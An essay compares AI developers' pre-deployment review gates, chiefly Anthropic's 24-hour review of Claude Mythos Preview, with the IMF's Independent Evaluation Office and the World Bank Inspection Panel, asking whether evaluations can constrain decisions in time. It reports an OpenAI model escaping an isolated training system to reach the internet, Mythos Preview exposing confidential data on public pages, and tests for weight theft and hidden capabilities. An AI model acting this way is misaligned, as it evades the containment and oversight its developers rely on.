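# Whether independent evaluation bodies can constrain deployment decisions before they are taken

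## When can an evaluation still change a deployment decision?

Independent evaluators judge an organisation's policies, projects or products without answering to its managers. Public bodies have used them for decades. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the development banks have permanent offices that study past programmes and report on what worked and what failed. Other evaluators examine a proposal before anyone may sign it, and some can stop it.

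A deployment decision is the choice to let the developer's own staff, customers or the public use an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Before deciding, the largest developers test a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, using both their own teams and outside groups. Even a good test can come too late to affect the decision.

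### One release, stage by stage

Claude Mythos Preview, built by the American developer Anthropic, is a large language model, a system that learns from text and can then write, program and operate software tools. The dates below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of its tests. Each stage has a commitment point, after which the developer can reverse its decision only with great difficulty. Anthropic does not mark these points, so they are inferred here from what each stage makes hard to undo.

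| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | Commitment point |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Regular automated audits of behaviour; early signs of unusually strong capabilities | A large training run starts, or the model gains a route to a live network |
| Internal deployment | A 24-hour review, then wide staff use from 24 February 2026 | Staff connect the model to company code, data and tools |
| Limited access | A small number of partners, for cyber defence; system card dated 7 April 2026 | Partners run the model on their own systems |
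| Public release | None | Anyone can use the model, and customers build on it |

Training seems to be the stage when a developer can most easily change course, because pausing a run loses only time and computing power, but even then a pause can come too late. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese news site ITHome, reports that on 20 September 2026 a model that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was training exploited a flaw in a network's address settings and gained limited access to the internet from a system that the company had meant to isolate. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, but this could not have recalled anything that the model had sent out. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, states more generally that risks now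 emerge earlier, during development itself.

Internal deployment adds more of the same kind of risk. ITHome notes that OpenAI's employees can then give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its staff, but it can't undo what the model has already done. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview had put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open in under 0.0002% of its outputs, apparently just to show the material to employees.

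After a public release, a developer cannot take back the help its model has already given to strangers. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so it restricted the model to a few partners. In June 2026 it released a later model, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. It kept a version without the relevant safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners.

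If an outside group had tested Mythos Preview through March 2026 and reported on 1 April, Anthropic could truthfully have advertised the report as coming before any public release. But Anthropic's staff would already have been using the model for five weeks, so the report would have come too late to affect the decision on internal deployment.

Anthropic did run a review before that earlier decision, the first time it had done so for any of its models. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use Mythos Preview, while specialists in alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and security ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding tools, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tested how willing it was to steal its own weights, the numbers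 that make up the trained model. The team recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the restriction.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and wrote that the most concerning behaviours had emerged only in that use. It said that the automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and that the worst behaviours are so rare that seeing one takes a great many sessions. It added that a small group of testers could not match the variety of tasks a whole staff provides, and that the 24-hour limit led the team to focus on blatant failures. This is the company's own account, but it is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe.

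An evaluation can fail even if it comes before the commitment point. In this case, it failed partly because it came so early, before ordinary use had produced the best evidence about the model. An evaluator who waits for that evidence will know more, but by then more of the deployment decision will already have been made.

### Two designs and two questions

A retrospective evaluation office, such as the IMF's, is a standing body that judges policies or projects after the organisation has decided on them or completed them. A pre-commitment review gate is a review that must take place before the decision-maker may commit, whether or not its verdict binds. Anthropic's 24-hour window was one such gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a series of gates. It divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review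 before a model may advance from one stage to the next.

When an evaluator gives its verdict and whether that verdict is binding are separate questions, though discussions of these designs often merge them. A transport regulator can issue a binding order to recall a defective car model long after the cars were sold. A gate before deployment may be purely advisory, so that managers must hear the reviewers but may then do as they like. A company that promises "pre-deployment testing" has said little about timing unless it specifies which deployment, and nothing about what happens if the results are bad.

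Delay undermines an evaluation even when its findings are not meant to be binding. In *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions* (2012), Robert Picciotto, a former head of evaluation at the World Bank, lists four ways to defeat an evaluation altogether. Those in charge can restrict information until no criticism is possible, control the evaluators' programme so that it yields nothing new, steer them towards insignificant topics, or delay the work or its disclosure until after the decisions it might have informed.

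A developer may delay an evaluation without acting in bad faith. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, says in its report on third-party assessments that member companies engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is a reasonable way to get good measurements, but it lets the company choose the timing of tests that could change its own deployment decision.

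A late evaluation can still inform the next decision. After reviewing its 24-hour window, Anthropic concluded that its testers should have rehearsed on an even earlier version of the model, and said it would invest in such rehearsals for future models. This came too late to help the staff who had already spent weeks working with early versions of Mythos Preview.

### Degrees of constraint

Whether a verdict binds is a matter of degree. The arrangements below run from the weakest formal hold on a decision-maker to the strongest.

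1. Advice, which the decision-maker may ignore. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations.
2. Published advice, which the decision-maker may ignore only in view of others. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will publish two reports on its work inside OpenAI; under the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
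3. A duty to answer. When the IMF's Executive Board endorses a recommendation from the evaluation office, the IMF must propose actions to address it, according to *The Institutional Role of Independent Evaluation*, a chapter in a book on the office.
4. A report that must exist before the decision. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).
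5. A block that a superior can override. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its staff's coding tools until research leadership lifted the block, and the testers themselves could only recommend.
6. A veto, meaning a power to stop a decision that the decision-maker cannot set aside. In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

The required report is the first item on the list that involves timing. The decision-maker must wait for the report but may still deploy, even if its findings are alarming. An executive who does so cannot later say that nobody had warned the company, provided that the report is candid and someone else can read it. If the same people write the report and make the decision, the requirement may produce little more than paperwork.

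The order concerns formal power, and practice can differ from it. A damaging public report may restrain a company more than an internal block that executives routinely lift. Findings can also change a decision when nobody has the power to insist. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what its tests had shown about hacking, and it states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require this. The case is good evidence that evaluation can inform a decision but weak evidence that it can constrain one, because Anthropic remained free to decide otherwise.

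### What independence means

An evaluator's independence is separate from when it evaluates and how much power it has. The most detailed standard for independence comes from the Evaluation Cooperation Group, in which the heads of evaluation at the IMF and the development banks agree on common methods. Its *Template for Assessing the Independence of Evaluation Organizations* divides independence into four senses and lists what to check for each.

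Organisational independence concerns the evaluation unit's place in the institution. The unit should sit outside the line of management that runs the activity, report to the head of the organisation or its governing board, and have access to staff, records and project sites. Behavioural independence concerns whether the unit chooses its own topics and has issued candid and critical reports, which a unit can fail to do even if it is organisationally independent.

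Protection from outside interference depends largely on who controls jobs and money. An assessor would ask who hires, pays and dismisses the head of the unit, whether management can withhold funds from an inquiry, and whether anyone can overrule the evaluators on the content of a report. The remaining sense of independence, avoiding conflicts of interest, covers financial stakes, family ties, job-seeking and past involvement. Staff should not evaluate a programme in which they had a decision-making role, because they lose impartiality when they judge a decision they helped to approve. Auditors call this a self-review threat. It matters for the choice between the two designs, because a reviewer who approves a release at a gate is badly placed to investigate the same release a year later.

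None of this requires an external evaluator. Picciotto argues that external evaluators often understand the operating context poorly and depend for their fees on the managers who retain them. An internal unit that answers to the organisation's highest governing body can know the facts better and be better protected from management. Survey evidence supports his worry about fees. Social Science Space (2016) reported a comparison of studies of evaluators in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all of the studies, the person who had hired the evaluator was the one who most often tried to influence the work. This finding does not show how many of those attempts succeeded.

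The Evaluation Cooperation Group's list contains no item on what an organisation must do with a finding, so an office could satisfy every item and still have no say over any decision. The IMF's evaluation office comes close to this. The Executive Board appoints its director for a single six-year term, after which the director cannot join the IMF's regular staff. The director selects the topics and the personnel, and the office alone decides what goes into its reports, but the IMF does not need the office's approval to make a loan.

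OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), it approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, beginning with GPT-4. On paper, the board had the authority that the IMF's evaluators lack, but it belonged to the two companies whose deployments it judged, and both stood to make money when it approved one.

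## How do the evaluation offices of the IMF and the development banks work?

The IMF lends to countries that cannot meet their payments abroad, usually in return for changes in economic policy, and advises all its members. In 2001 it set up the Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) to study how well it does this work. The office's *Terms of Reference for the Independent Evaluation Office* (2015) say it exists to help the IMF learn, strengthen the IMF's external credibility, and support oversight by the Executive Board, which represents the member countries and approves loans. *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), the fourth outside review of the office, ranked oversight first because nobody else could regularly give the Board independent advice.

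The office has no say over individual loans, so it can affect lending only by persuading the Board and management to handle later loans differently.

### Staff and money

The rules protect the office's director from the IMF's managers more than from its Board. The director serves a single six-year term and cannot join the IMF's regular staff afterwards, so has no later job there to gain by softening criticism. The Board, however, can end the appointment at any time and, in exceptional circumstances, can extend it by up to one year.

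Most full-time staff at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office must come from outside the IMF. Under the office's *Director, Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) Terms of Reference*, the director can appoint and promote them without approval from IMF staff. This separation may make it harder to recruit from within the IMF. Only 10% of the IMF staff who answered a survey for García-Silva and colleagues agreed that working at the office would help their careers.

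The director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) draws up the office's budget separately from management's budget process, and the Board approves it. According to the IEO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the office has 18 staff posts, including the director's, and spent $7.18 million in the 2025 financial year. Its budget has not grown in real terms since the 2011 financial year.

### One evaluation from start to finish

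Since 2002 the IMF has had a policy on exceptional access, meaning loans above its normal limits. The policy sets four criteria for such a loan, including a high probability that the country's public debt is sustainable. The Board received the evaluation office's assessment of this policy in December 2024.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) collects topic suggestions from Board members, managers, governments and the public. It then draws up a list of about ten and hears Board members' views, but the director alone decides. In the most recent round, the office published *Possible Topics for Future IEO Evaluations, 2026–27* in November 2025. According to the IMF website, it announced on 6 January 2026 that it would study the IMF's advice on monetary policy and the place of political economy in the Fund's work.

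This freedom is unusual. For *The IEO among its Peers*, de las Casas and Pedraglio interviewed evaluators at six other international institutions and found that those offices needed their Boards to approve their work plans. At some of them, managers could request evaluations, and managers had ended one at the planning stage. De las Casas works for the IMF office, which is a reason to discount the comparison a little, but García-Silva and colleagues also found that people generally saw the office as more independent than its peers. Their one criticism of the director's freedom was that the office kept no written record of why it had chosen or rejected a topic.

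The team then writes an issues paper, which sets out the scope of the study and the date after which the team will not consider new events. The Board discusses this paper informally but does not vote on it.

Under the IMF IEO's *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), IMF staff must provide the documents and data that the office requests, and must agree to interviews. The office approaches them directly, without telling their managers. There are three exceptions to the duty to provide documents:

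- material under attorney-client privilege;
- personal information about employees and job candidates;
- confidential communications in management's "zone of privacy", which covers exchanges between the managing director or deputies and people outside the IMF, and exchanges within and between their own offices.

If a department and the IMF's evaluation office disagree about a request for information, the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee mediates, and the Board makes the final decision. The director's terms of reference list attorney-client privilege as the only exception to the office's access, so the zone of privacy is a significant further limit. An evaluator who wants to know why the IMF made a controversial loan may need the conversations that the zone protects.

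For the study of exceptional access, the team drew on 38 loan arrangements from 2002 to mid-2023 and judged only about a third of the programmes successful. The programmes' policies differed little from those attached to ordinary loans, even though the IMF had meant the larger loans to carry stronger safeguards. Once a loan was under way, staff rarely changed their assessment of whether the country met the criteria.

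Managers and staff comment on the draft, but the office need not follow their comments. After the director approves the final version, the office makes only minor factual corrections. Evaluations have taken about 23 months on average over the past decade, and the office now aims for closer to 18. By comparison, Anthropic took six weeks to move Claude Mythos Preview from wide staff use to outside partners.

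Before the Board discusses a report, the managing director circulates a statement giving a view on each recommendation. The managing director or another senior manager chairs the meeting. Under the "rule of silence", a Board member who does not comment on a recommendation is counted as agreeing with management's statement, so when management opposes a recommendation, the office needs Board members to speak in favor of that recommendation. The office did not face this problem with its evaluation of exceptional access, because the managing director welcomed the evaluation and all five recommendations won broad support.

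The office publishes its report with management's comments and the Board's conclusions. There is a strong presumption in favour of prompt publication, though the Board can decide otherwise in exceptional circumstances.

Management then has six months to present a plan for carrying out the recommendations the Board has endorsed. The Evaluation Committee discussed the plan on exceptional access on 22 July 2025, seven months after the Board meeting, and the Board endorsed it that summer. The office's first recommendation was a dedicated review of the policy, which the IMF had not reviewed comprehensively since 2004. Management agreed to launch one, but set no starting date and would first finish a wider review of how the IMF designs its loan programmes and sets their conditions. It had already postponed that wider review from the 2025 financial year to 2026 or 2027, according to the IMF's *Fifteenth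 Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025).

Each year the IMF's internal auditors check how far management has carried out its plans, and the Board discusses their report.

### The clause on current programmes

Under its terms of reference, the office is to "avoid interfering with operational activities, including current programs". A program here is a loan together with the policies the borrowing government has agreed to follow.

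De las Casas and Pedraglio trace the clause to the arguments over whether to create the office. The IMF was much more secretive then, and many of those with a stake in it opposed an independent evaluator. Board members worried that evaluators might disrupt sensitive negotiations with governments. The group that designed the office treated such safeguards as temporary, to last until the evaluators had earned some credibility, but the clause is still there more than two decades later.

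None of the six other offices in the comparison has a rule like it. Evaluators there said such a rule would be impossible for them because they constantly study operations that are still running. Some thought interfering could be good if it corrected a mistake. They did accept that the IMF's work is unusually sensitive.

The clause is vague enough to cover almost anything, since most of the IMF's work is always in progress. In practice, it has restricted evaluations of loans more than those of economic advice and training. The office also adopted a policy of avoiding single-country evaluations. The last one on its list of completed work, on Jordan, dates from 2005.

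This caution made the IMF office slow. The World Bank's evaluators published a first report on the bank's response to the global financial crisis in 2010. The IMF office published its equivalent in 2014, although it had reported in 2011 on the IMF's failure to foresee trouble before the crisis. Its study of the loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal followed in 2016.

The office tried a quicker approach when it evaluated the IMF's emergency response to COVID-19. It began while the pandemic was still affecting economies, gave the Board its emerging findings in March 2022, and completed the report a year later. García-Silva and colleagues thought this had worked without disturbing current loans. They called the clause "both a safeguard and a barrier" and argued that it left enough room for more studies of this kind. They also proposed deciding when the clause should apply by how sensitive an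 evaluation would be. Judging the impact of a loan while the IMF is still negotiating with the borrower would be the most sensitive case, while asking whether a new training scheme makes sense would be among the least.

The office's 2025 policy allows early-stage evaluations, which begin while a policy is being introduced or afterwards, but before anyone can judge its final results. The clause now takes effect mainly through a cut-off date for evidence. This date usually falls on or shortly after the date of the issues paper, but the office can set a later one after consulting IMF staff. The office can always use public documents to describe current developments.

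Even an early-stage evaluation can begin years after the decision it examines. The office began one on the IMF's climate work in September 2024, three years after the IMF had adopted its climate strategy, and published it in June 2026. The report did come in time for other decisions. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, expected the recommendations to inform the IMF's ongoing reviews of lending conditions and economic surveillance (*New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate*, 2026).

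### The World Bank and the regional banks

The development banks finance roads, schools, power plants and economic reforms, often over many years, and their evaluators handle far more individual cases than the IMF's do. The figures below, from de las Casas and Pedraglio, are for the 2021 financial year.

| Institution | Office founded | Staff | Budget ($ million) | Share of institution's budget | Reports a year |
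|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 1973 | 109 | 37.3 | 1.4% | 473 |
| Asian Development Bank | 1978 | 60 | 14.8 | 1.9% | 89 |
| African Development Bank | 1980 | 40 | 10.4 | 1.8% | 11 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 1999 | 25 | 8.4 | 1.4% | 18 |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 1992 | 18 | 4.4 | 0.8% | 8–10 |
| IMF | 2001 | 15 | 6.2 | 0.5% | 2–3 |

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) presents its reports to a committee of the Bank's Board rather than to the full Board. Some evaluators prefer this because a committee can give a report more time. The head of the IEG can also issue a statement for any Board discussion without being invited to. This appears to include discussions of proposals the Board has not yet approved. The Board could then consider the IEG's advice before deciding, though it would not have to follow it.

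Much of the IEG's work is validation. When a project ends, the staff responsible for it rate its results, and the evaluators check whether the evidence supports that rating. The IMF office does no validation, which probably explains most of the gap between its two or three reports and the IEG's 473. Validation also limits a self-review threat within the Bank, because the people who ran a project do not have the final word on whether it succeeded.

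Validation may influence a decision beforehand, because a manager who knows that an evaluator will check the results has a reason to plan more carefully, or at least promise less. An IMF official has less reason to expect such a check. De las Casas and Pedraglio acknowledge that fewer evaluations may weaken discipline, but evaluators elsewhere also told them that too many reports led to mechanical responses and little change.

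The IEG also evaluates policies and problems across the whole institution, such as the Bank's response to the financial crisis and its work in countries affected by conflict. These corporate and thematic evaluations are the closest to what the IMF office does. According to García-Silva and colleagues, the IEG can also run "real-time" evaluations, which examine programmes during design or implementation so that managers and the Board can still correct them.

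Real-time evaluation is difficult, and of the offices compared, only those of the Asian and African development banks reported experience with it. The Asian bank's real-time study of its response to the 2008–09 crisis appeared in June 2011. The study may have helped managers while it was under way, but the published report came too late to change the bank's first response.

Some offices become involved even earlier, while bank staff are designing a new operation. They pass on lessons from past evaluations and make sure that the project will collect the data needed to assess it later. But helping with the design gives the evaluators a stake in the result.

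### The case for looking back

Evaluators who wait can see how a decision turned out. When the IMF considers an exceptionally large loan, its staff can only forecast whether the borrower's debt will be sustainable and whether private lenders will return. Two decades later, the IMF's evaluation office could count how many programmes backed by such loans had failed.

The office found that exceptional loans succeeded about as often as ordinary ones, but this does not show what effect the policy had. Countries that need very large loans are probably in deeper trouble, so an equal success rate might mean that the policy added nothing, or that it did well in harder cases. To find out which, an evaluator would have to estimate what would have happened without the policy, and the IMF office does not carry out quantitative impact studies of this kind. An evaluator from another institution told de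 las Casas and Pedraglio that the IMF office's work was interesting and influential, but "research, not evaluation work".

Evaluating past work also reduces the self-review threat. De las Casas and Pedraglio warn that an evaluator who helped to design a project becomes a "biased observer" of it. The IMF office limits this risk by staying out of loan design, but it cannot avoid it completely because some of its recommendations become IMF policy. In its stock-taking evaluations, the office returns to old subjects and assesses, among other things, whether its own earlier recommendations are still useful.

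The threat does not rule out review before a decision either, but it is a reason to divide the work. An organisation could have one team examine proposals and another evaluate the results, which would solve the problem for individual reviewers. Both teams might still hesitate to embarrass the office they share, so complete separation would require two offices, which would cost more.

Defenders of the clause also reasonably argue that evaluation could harm loan negotiations. A government seeking a loan may be facing a currency crisis, and a critical report from inside the IMF could weaken the IMF's negotiators or alarm investors. This argument is strong for a loan under negotiation and much weaker for advice, training or general lending rules. It justifies keeping some findings confidential for a time, but not a ban on producing them. The argument applies less well to a company deciding whether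 to release a product, because the company is usually not negotiating with a government in crisis.

Waiting probably doesn't protect evaluators from pressure either. Evaluators at the development banks described interference while they were planning their studies, when managers could still narrow or stop the studies. At the IMF, over 80% of the staff who answered García-Silva and colleagues' survey thought that management and the strategy department had at least some influence on the evaluation office's choice of topics. The survey measured perceptions and does not show that anyone gave way. Still, managers have just as much reason to care about what an evaluation will cover when it comes late.

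### What happens to the recommendations

Evaluators have found it easier to win the Board's endorsement than to get the work done. The auditors' November 2025 report covered 48 actions that management had promised in response to earlier evaluations. Staff had completed 24 of them over the year. Of the 24 still open, 16 were overdue, including 11 that had missed their deadlines during that year. Six were waiting for a single guidance note.

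The previous report, in November 2024, recorded 49 of 91 actions as completed and 13 of the remaining 42 as overdue. The completion rates in these two years, 50% and 54%, were well above the average of 35% for the seven monitoring rounds up to 2024. If every open action had a 35% chance of completion each year, about 27% would still be open after three years. Difficult actions presumably take longer. The plan that followed a 2013 evaluation of the IMF's role as an adviser to governments stayed on the monitoring list until after the 2025 round.

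These percentages show whether management did what it had promised, which may be less than the office wanted, because management writes the actions. The auditors state in a footnote that they do not assess whether the actions were effective. Some completed actions were substantial, such as finding more money for long-term lending to poor countries, but another was a week of events about small developing states. The IMF also completed an action on how long its staff should work on one country, but the office doubted that it would give governments enough continuity, and the Board largely agreed.

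Outside reviewers have complained about follow-up from the beginning. According to García-Silva and colleagues, who summarise the three earlier reviews, the 2006 reviewers asked for a more systematic way of tracking recommendations. The 2013 reviewers found that the process lacked strong ownership by the Board and involved potential conflicts of interest with management. In February 2014, the internal auditors took over the monitoring from the IMF's strategy department, which also helps to write the plans.

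The third review, in 2018, still found that the office had little effect inside the IMF. All three reviewers had been IMF governors, Board members or their alternates, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018). García-Silva had also sat on the Board, according to the IMF's announcement of the results of his review (2024). The reviewers' backgrounds make it hard to dismiss these criticisms as the work of hostile outsiders.

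By 2024 the reviewers saw important progress, though they still thought the process too bureaucratic. Over 30% of the IMF staff who answered their survey rated management poorly on carrying out recommendations, and over 60% said the office should do more to win staff support for them. About 60% considered the office independent or very independent, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than in 2017. The review reports this drop only in a footnote, and its main text describes views of the office's independence as not markedly changed. Only 158 staff responded, and response rates were around 10–15%, so the drop may partly reflect who chose to answer.

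Most of the evaluators whom de las Casas and Pedraglio interviewed would rather monitor their own recommendations than leave the task to auditors. They argued that the person who wrote a recommendation can best tell whether an action serves its purpose or only complies on paper. Evaluators already do this monitoring at the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries. Its evaluation office, the GEF IEO, has reported on implementation every year since 2006. Until 2023 it measured progress against the recommendations that the facility's governing council had endorsed. It now measures progress against management's action plan for each recommendation, so management sets the standard even where evaluators do the monitoring.

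## Can a body that looks back affect a decision that is still open?

A development bank approves a loan, signs it, pays it out over several years and then considers the next one. A body that studies past conduct can therefore still affect a decision that is partly open. Someone may complain before the bank pays out the money, a finding may change the rules for the next loan, or staff may take more care because they expect someone to judge them later.

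### A complaint before the money moves

The World Bank's Board created the Inspection Panel in September 1993, after an outside review found that the Bank had broken its own rules in financing the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. The Panel examines whether Bank staff followed the Bank's policies, while the Bank's evaluators assess whether a project worked. In practice, the Panel nearly always acts only after someone complains. It has three members, who serve a single five-year term and can't work for the Bank afterwards.

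Bradlow (1996), in *A Test Case for the World Bank*, sets out the original procedure:

1. Two or more people in the borrowing country complain in writing that the Bank has breached its policies and that the breach has harmed them or is likely to. They must have raised the matter with Bank staff first.
2. Management has 21 days to answer.
3. The Panel has another 21 days to recommend for or against an investigation.
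4. The Board decides whether to allow one.
5. The Panel investigates, with access to relevant staff and records, and reports to the Board and the Bank's president.
6. Management has six weeks to respond. The Board then makes the final decision, with no deadline.

People can file a complaint while staff are still designing a project, because the complaint can concern harm that is likely but has not yet happened. The original rules allowed complaints until the Bank had paid out 95% of the loan. Later reforms extended that deadline and added a dispute resolution service, according to Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*.

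The Panel can investigate only the Bank's conduct, not the borrowing government's. It also cannot order a remedy, according to its 25th-anniversary history, published by the World Bank. The Board can still approve the loan while a complaint is pending.

### Arun III

Arun III was to be a 201-megawatt hydroelectric dam in eastern Nepal, with a 122-kilometre access road. It would have cost about $800 million, more than the government's annual budget. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, proposed to lend $136.1 million.

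When four Nepali citizens complained on 24 October 1994, IDA had negotiated terms with Nepal, but the Board had not approved the loan. The Board had approved only a 1989 credit for an access road along a different route. Construction of that road never began, though the government had taken land for it.

Management denied any breach. It sent its answer to the Board's directors before they received the Panel's recommendation, which Bradlow considers an attempt to influence them outside the procedure. In December the Panel recommended an investigation, but the directors put off a decision, partly to hear from Nepal's newly elected government, as a British minister explained in Hansard's *Arun Project, Nepal*.

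On 2 February 1995 the Board authorised an investigation of environmental assessment, indigenous peoples and resettlement. The decision, reproduced in the Inspection Panel's *Inspection of Arun 111 Hydroelectric Project Authorized* (1995), allowed the Panel to begin fieldwork only after Nepal had asked for the money, which Nepal did in March.

The complainants had also argued that the Bank had not properly studied cheaper alternatives. The Panel thought the Bank should have analysed these more carefully, but did not recommend investigating the point because it saw no use in repeating the staff's work.

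IDA sent its own mission to Nepal in April and proposed remedies. The Panel followed in late May and held 13 public meetings, which over a thousand people attended. Its report of 21 June (Inspection Panel, 1995) found that the Bank had started appraising the project before the environmental assessment of the new road was finished, and that IDA had failed to supervise resettlement properly under the older road credit. But it concluded overall that IDA was "moving towards and intends to comply in substance" with its policies, which fell well short of advising the Bank to cancel the dam.

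James Wolfensohn, who had just become the Bank's president, asked Maurice Strong, a former United Nations official, for a separate review. In early August, Wolfensohn withdrew the offer. *World Bank chief to refuse Nepali request for Arun dam* (Chatterjee, 1995) reports that he telephoned Nepal's prime minister to tell him of this "personal decision". The Board never met formally to consider the Panel's report. The other lenders would not go ahead without the Bank, so the project collapsed.

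The Bank gave four reasons. Nepal lacked the capacity to carry out the project, could not raise electricity prices enough, and might have to cut spending on health and education. The Bank had also failed to find enough money from other sources. The Panel had stressed Nepal's weak capacity, but the other three reasons were mainly financial, and the Panel had not investigated the project's finances.

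Many other people were pushing in the same direction:

- Six days before the complaint, the leader of a Nepali opposition party asked the Bank to wait for elections, which his party went on to win. Poudel (2004), in *A Decade After Arun Debacle Hurting The Poor*, an article hostile to the cancellation, considers this letter the main cause of the project's death.
- Protesters put pressure on the Japanese and German governments, according to Nepali Times' *Arun III*. Both countries were due to help pay for the dam.
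- The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment found that the environmental study lacked the information needed to judge the project's social effects and its safeguards.
- A former Bank official named Karcher, whom the campaigner Udall quotes, said that staff had put their energy into making the case for the dam and had neglected the alternatives.

The Panel probably had its greatest effect by helping to keep the decision open. The complaint and investigation took eight months, during which both Nepal's government and the Bank's president changed. But the directors also wanted to wait to hear from the new government, so the Panel cannot have caused all of the delay. Wolfensohn did credit the public debate with making staff more concerned about the risks.

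The cancellation also had drawbacks. Poudel describes villagers who, without the road, would still have to walk seven days to fetch salt, and Nepal's power cuts continued.

### The China Western Poverty Reduction Project

One of this project's three parts would have moved some 58,000 people to a new area of Qinghai, a province in western China. The International Campaign for Tibet, an American group, complained to the Panel that the move would harm Tibetans. The Inspection Panel's *Report and Recommendation on Request for Inspection* records that the Panel received the complaint on 18 June 1999 and that the Board approved financing six days later.

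The Board approved the full $160 million but held back the $40 million for Qinghai. Work there could not start, and the Bank would not release the money, until the Board had decided what to do about any Panel review. The Bank called this "an unusual move" in its press release, reproduced in Probe International's *World Bank approves China Western Poverty Reduction Project* (1999). The Panel could not have ordered such a pause itself.

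In July the World Bank's *Management Report and Recommendation* claimed that the project was substantially in compliance, apart from the late release of some documents. China objected to an investigation because the complaint came from a foreign group rather than local people. The Panel left that objection to the Board, which avoided ruling on it by ordering an investigation on its own authority on 9 September.

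The Panel submitted its report, *The Qinghai Project* (2000), on 28 April 2000. It found that staff had put the project in too low a category of environmental risk, and that people in the area seemed afraid to speak freely. Management then conceded that it should have analysed the environmental effects more thoroughly, involved local people more and better protected the confidentiality of those it consulted. It proposed further studies and other remedies, which China accepted.

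When the directors discussed this plan in early July, most would not adopt it unless the project came back to the Board for approval after the studies. China rejected any further condition and said it would pay for the Qinghai part itself and build it "in its own way", according to the World Bank (2000). China formally ended the Bank's involvement, but it did so because the Board had refused to approve the plan as it stood.

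Politics played a large part. The Dalai Lama and the actor Richard Gere had opposed the project, and China's director complained that some shareholders were using the Bank's policies for political purposes. But Clare Short, the British minister responsible, told Parliament that Britain, itself a shareholder, had scrutinised the project and found it basically beneficial, though she also supported withholding the money (Hansard (2000)).

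The Panel's influence is easier to see here than in Nepal. Management dropped its claim of substantial compliance after the Panel reported, and the directors were debating a plan written to answer the Panel's findings. But the Board controlled only the Bank's money. If China went ahead alone, it would no longer have to follow the Bank's resettlement rules, so the people the Panel was meant to protect could have ended up worse off. A company controls the whole decision to release its own product, so a similar refusal by its board would have more effect.

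### Who keeps the decision open?

In both cases, someone with more power than the Panel kept the decision open while the Panel worked. This was not routine in the early years, when only two of the Panel's first 15 cases led to investigations and the Board rejected the Panel's recommendation to investigate in four.

Managers also learned to present a plan of remedies before the Board voted. Ibrahim Shihata, then the Bank's chief lawyer, observed that if the Board thought the plan good enough, an investigation became unnecessary. Sometimes this helped the complainants, but without an investigation there was no independent finding on what had gone wrong. In 1996 seasonal farmers in Bangladesh complained that the new Jamuna bridge was flooding the river islands where they grew crops. Management and the government agreed to compensate them, and the Panel decided it did not need to investigate.

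The Board reformed the process in 1999 and, over the following decade, approved all 20 of the Panel's recommendations to investigate. The Board still makes the final decision. In June 2026 the boards of the World Bank Group agreed to merge the Panel with two other complaints bodies, and the new body will report directly to the boards, according to the World Bank (2026). The boards approved the merger before its policy framework existed, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).

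The *Statement on WBG Boards Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026), from the campaign group Bank Information Center, makes a more serious charge. It accuses the Board of interfering with the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, one of the merging bodies, and says the Ombudsman's head resigned in protest. The office handles complaints about the Group's private-sector investments. This is one side's account, but the reporting line makes such interference possible.

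### A finding that changes the next decision

The IMF changed its rules for unusually large loans after a failure, but the dates rule out its evaluation office as the cause.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The IMF adopts special rules for exceptional access | Executive Board |
| May 2010 | Greece receives a loan under a new exemption | Executive Board |
| June 2013 | The IMF publishes a critical review of that loan | IMF staff |
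| January 2016 | The IMF removes the exemption | Executive Board |
| July 2016 | A report on Greece, Ireland and Portugal appears | Evaluation office |
| December 2024 | The Board receives an evaluation of the large-loan policy | Evaluation office |

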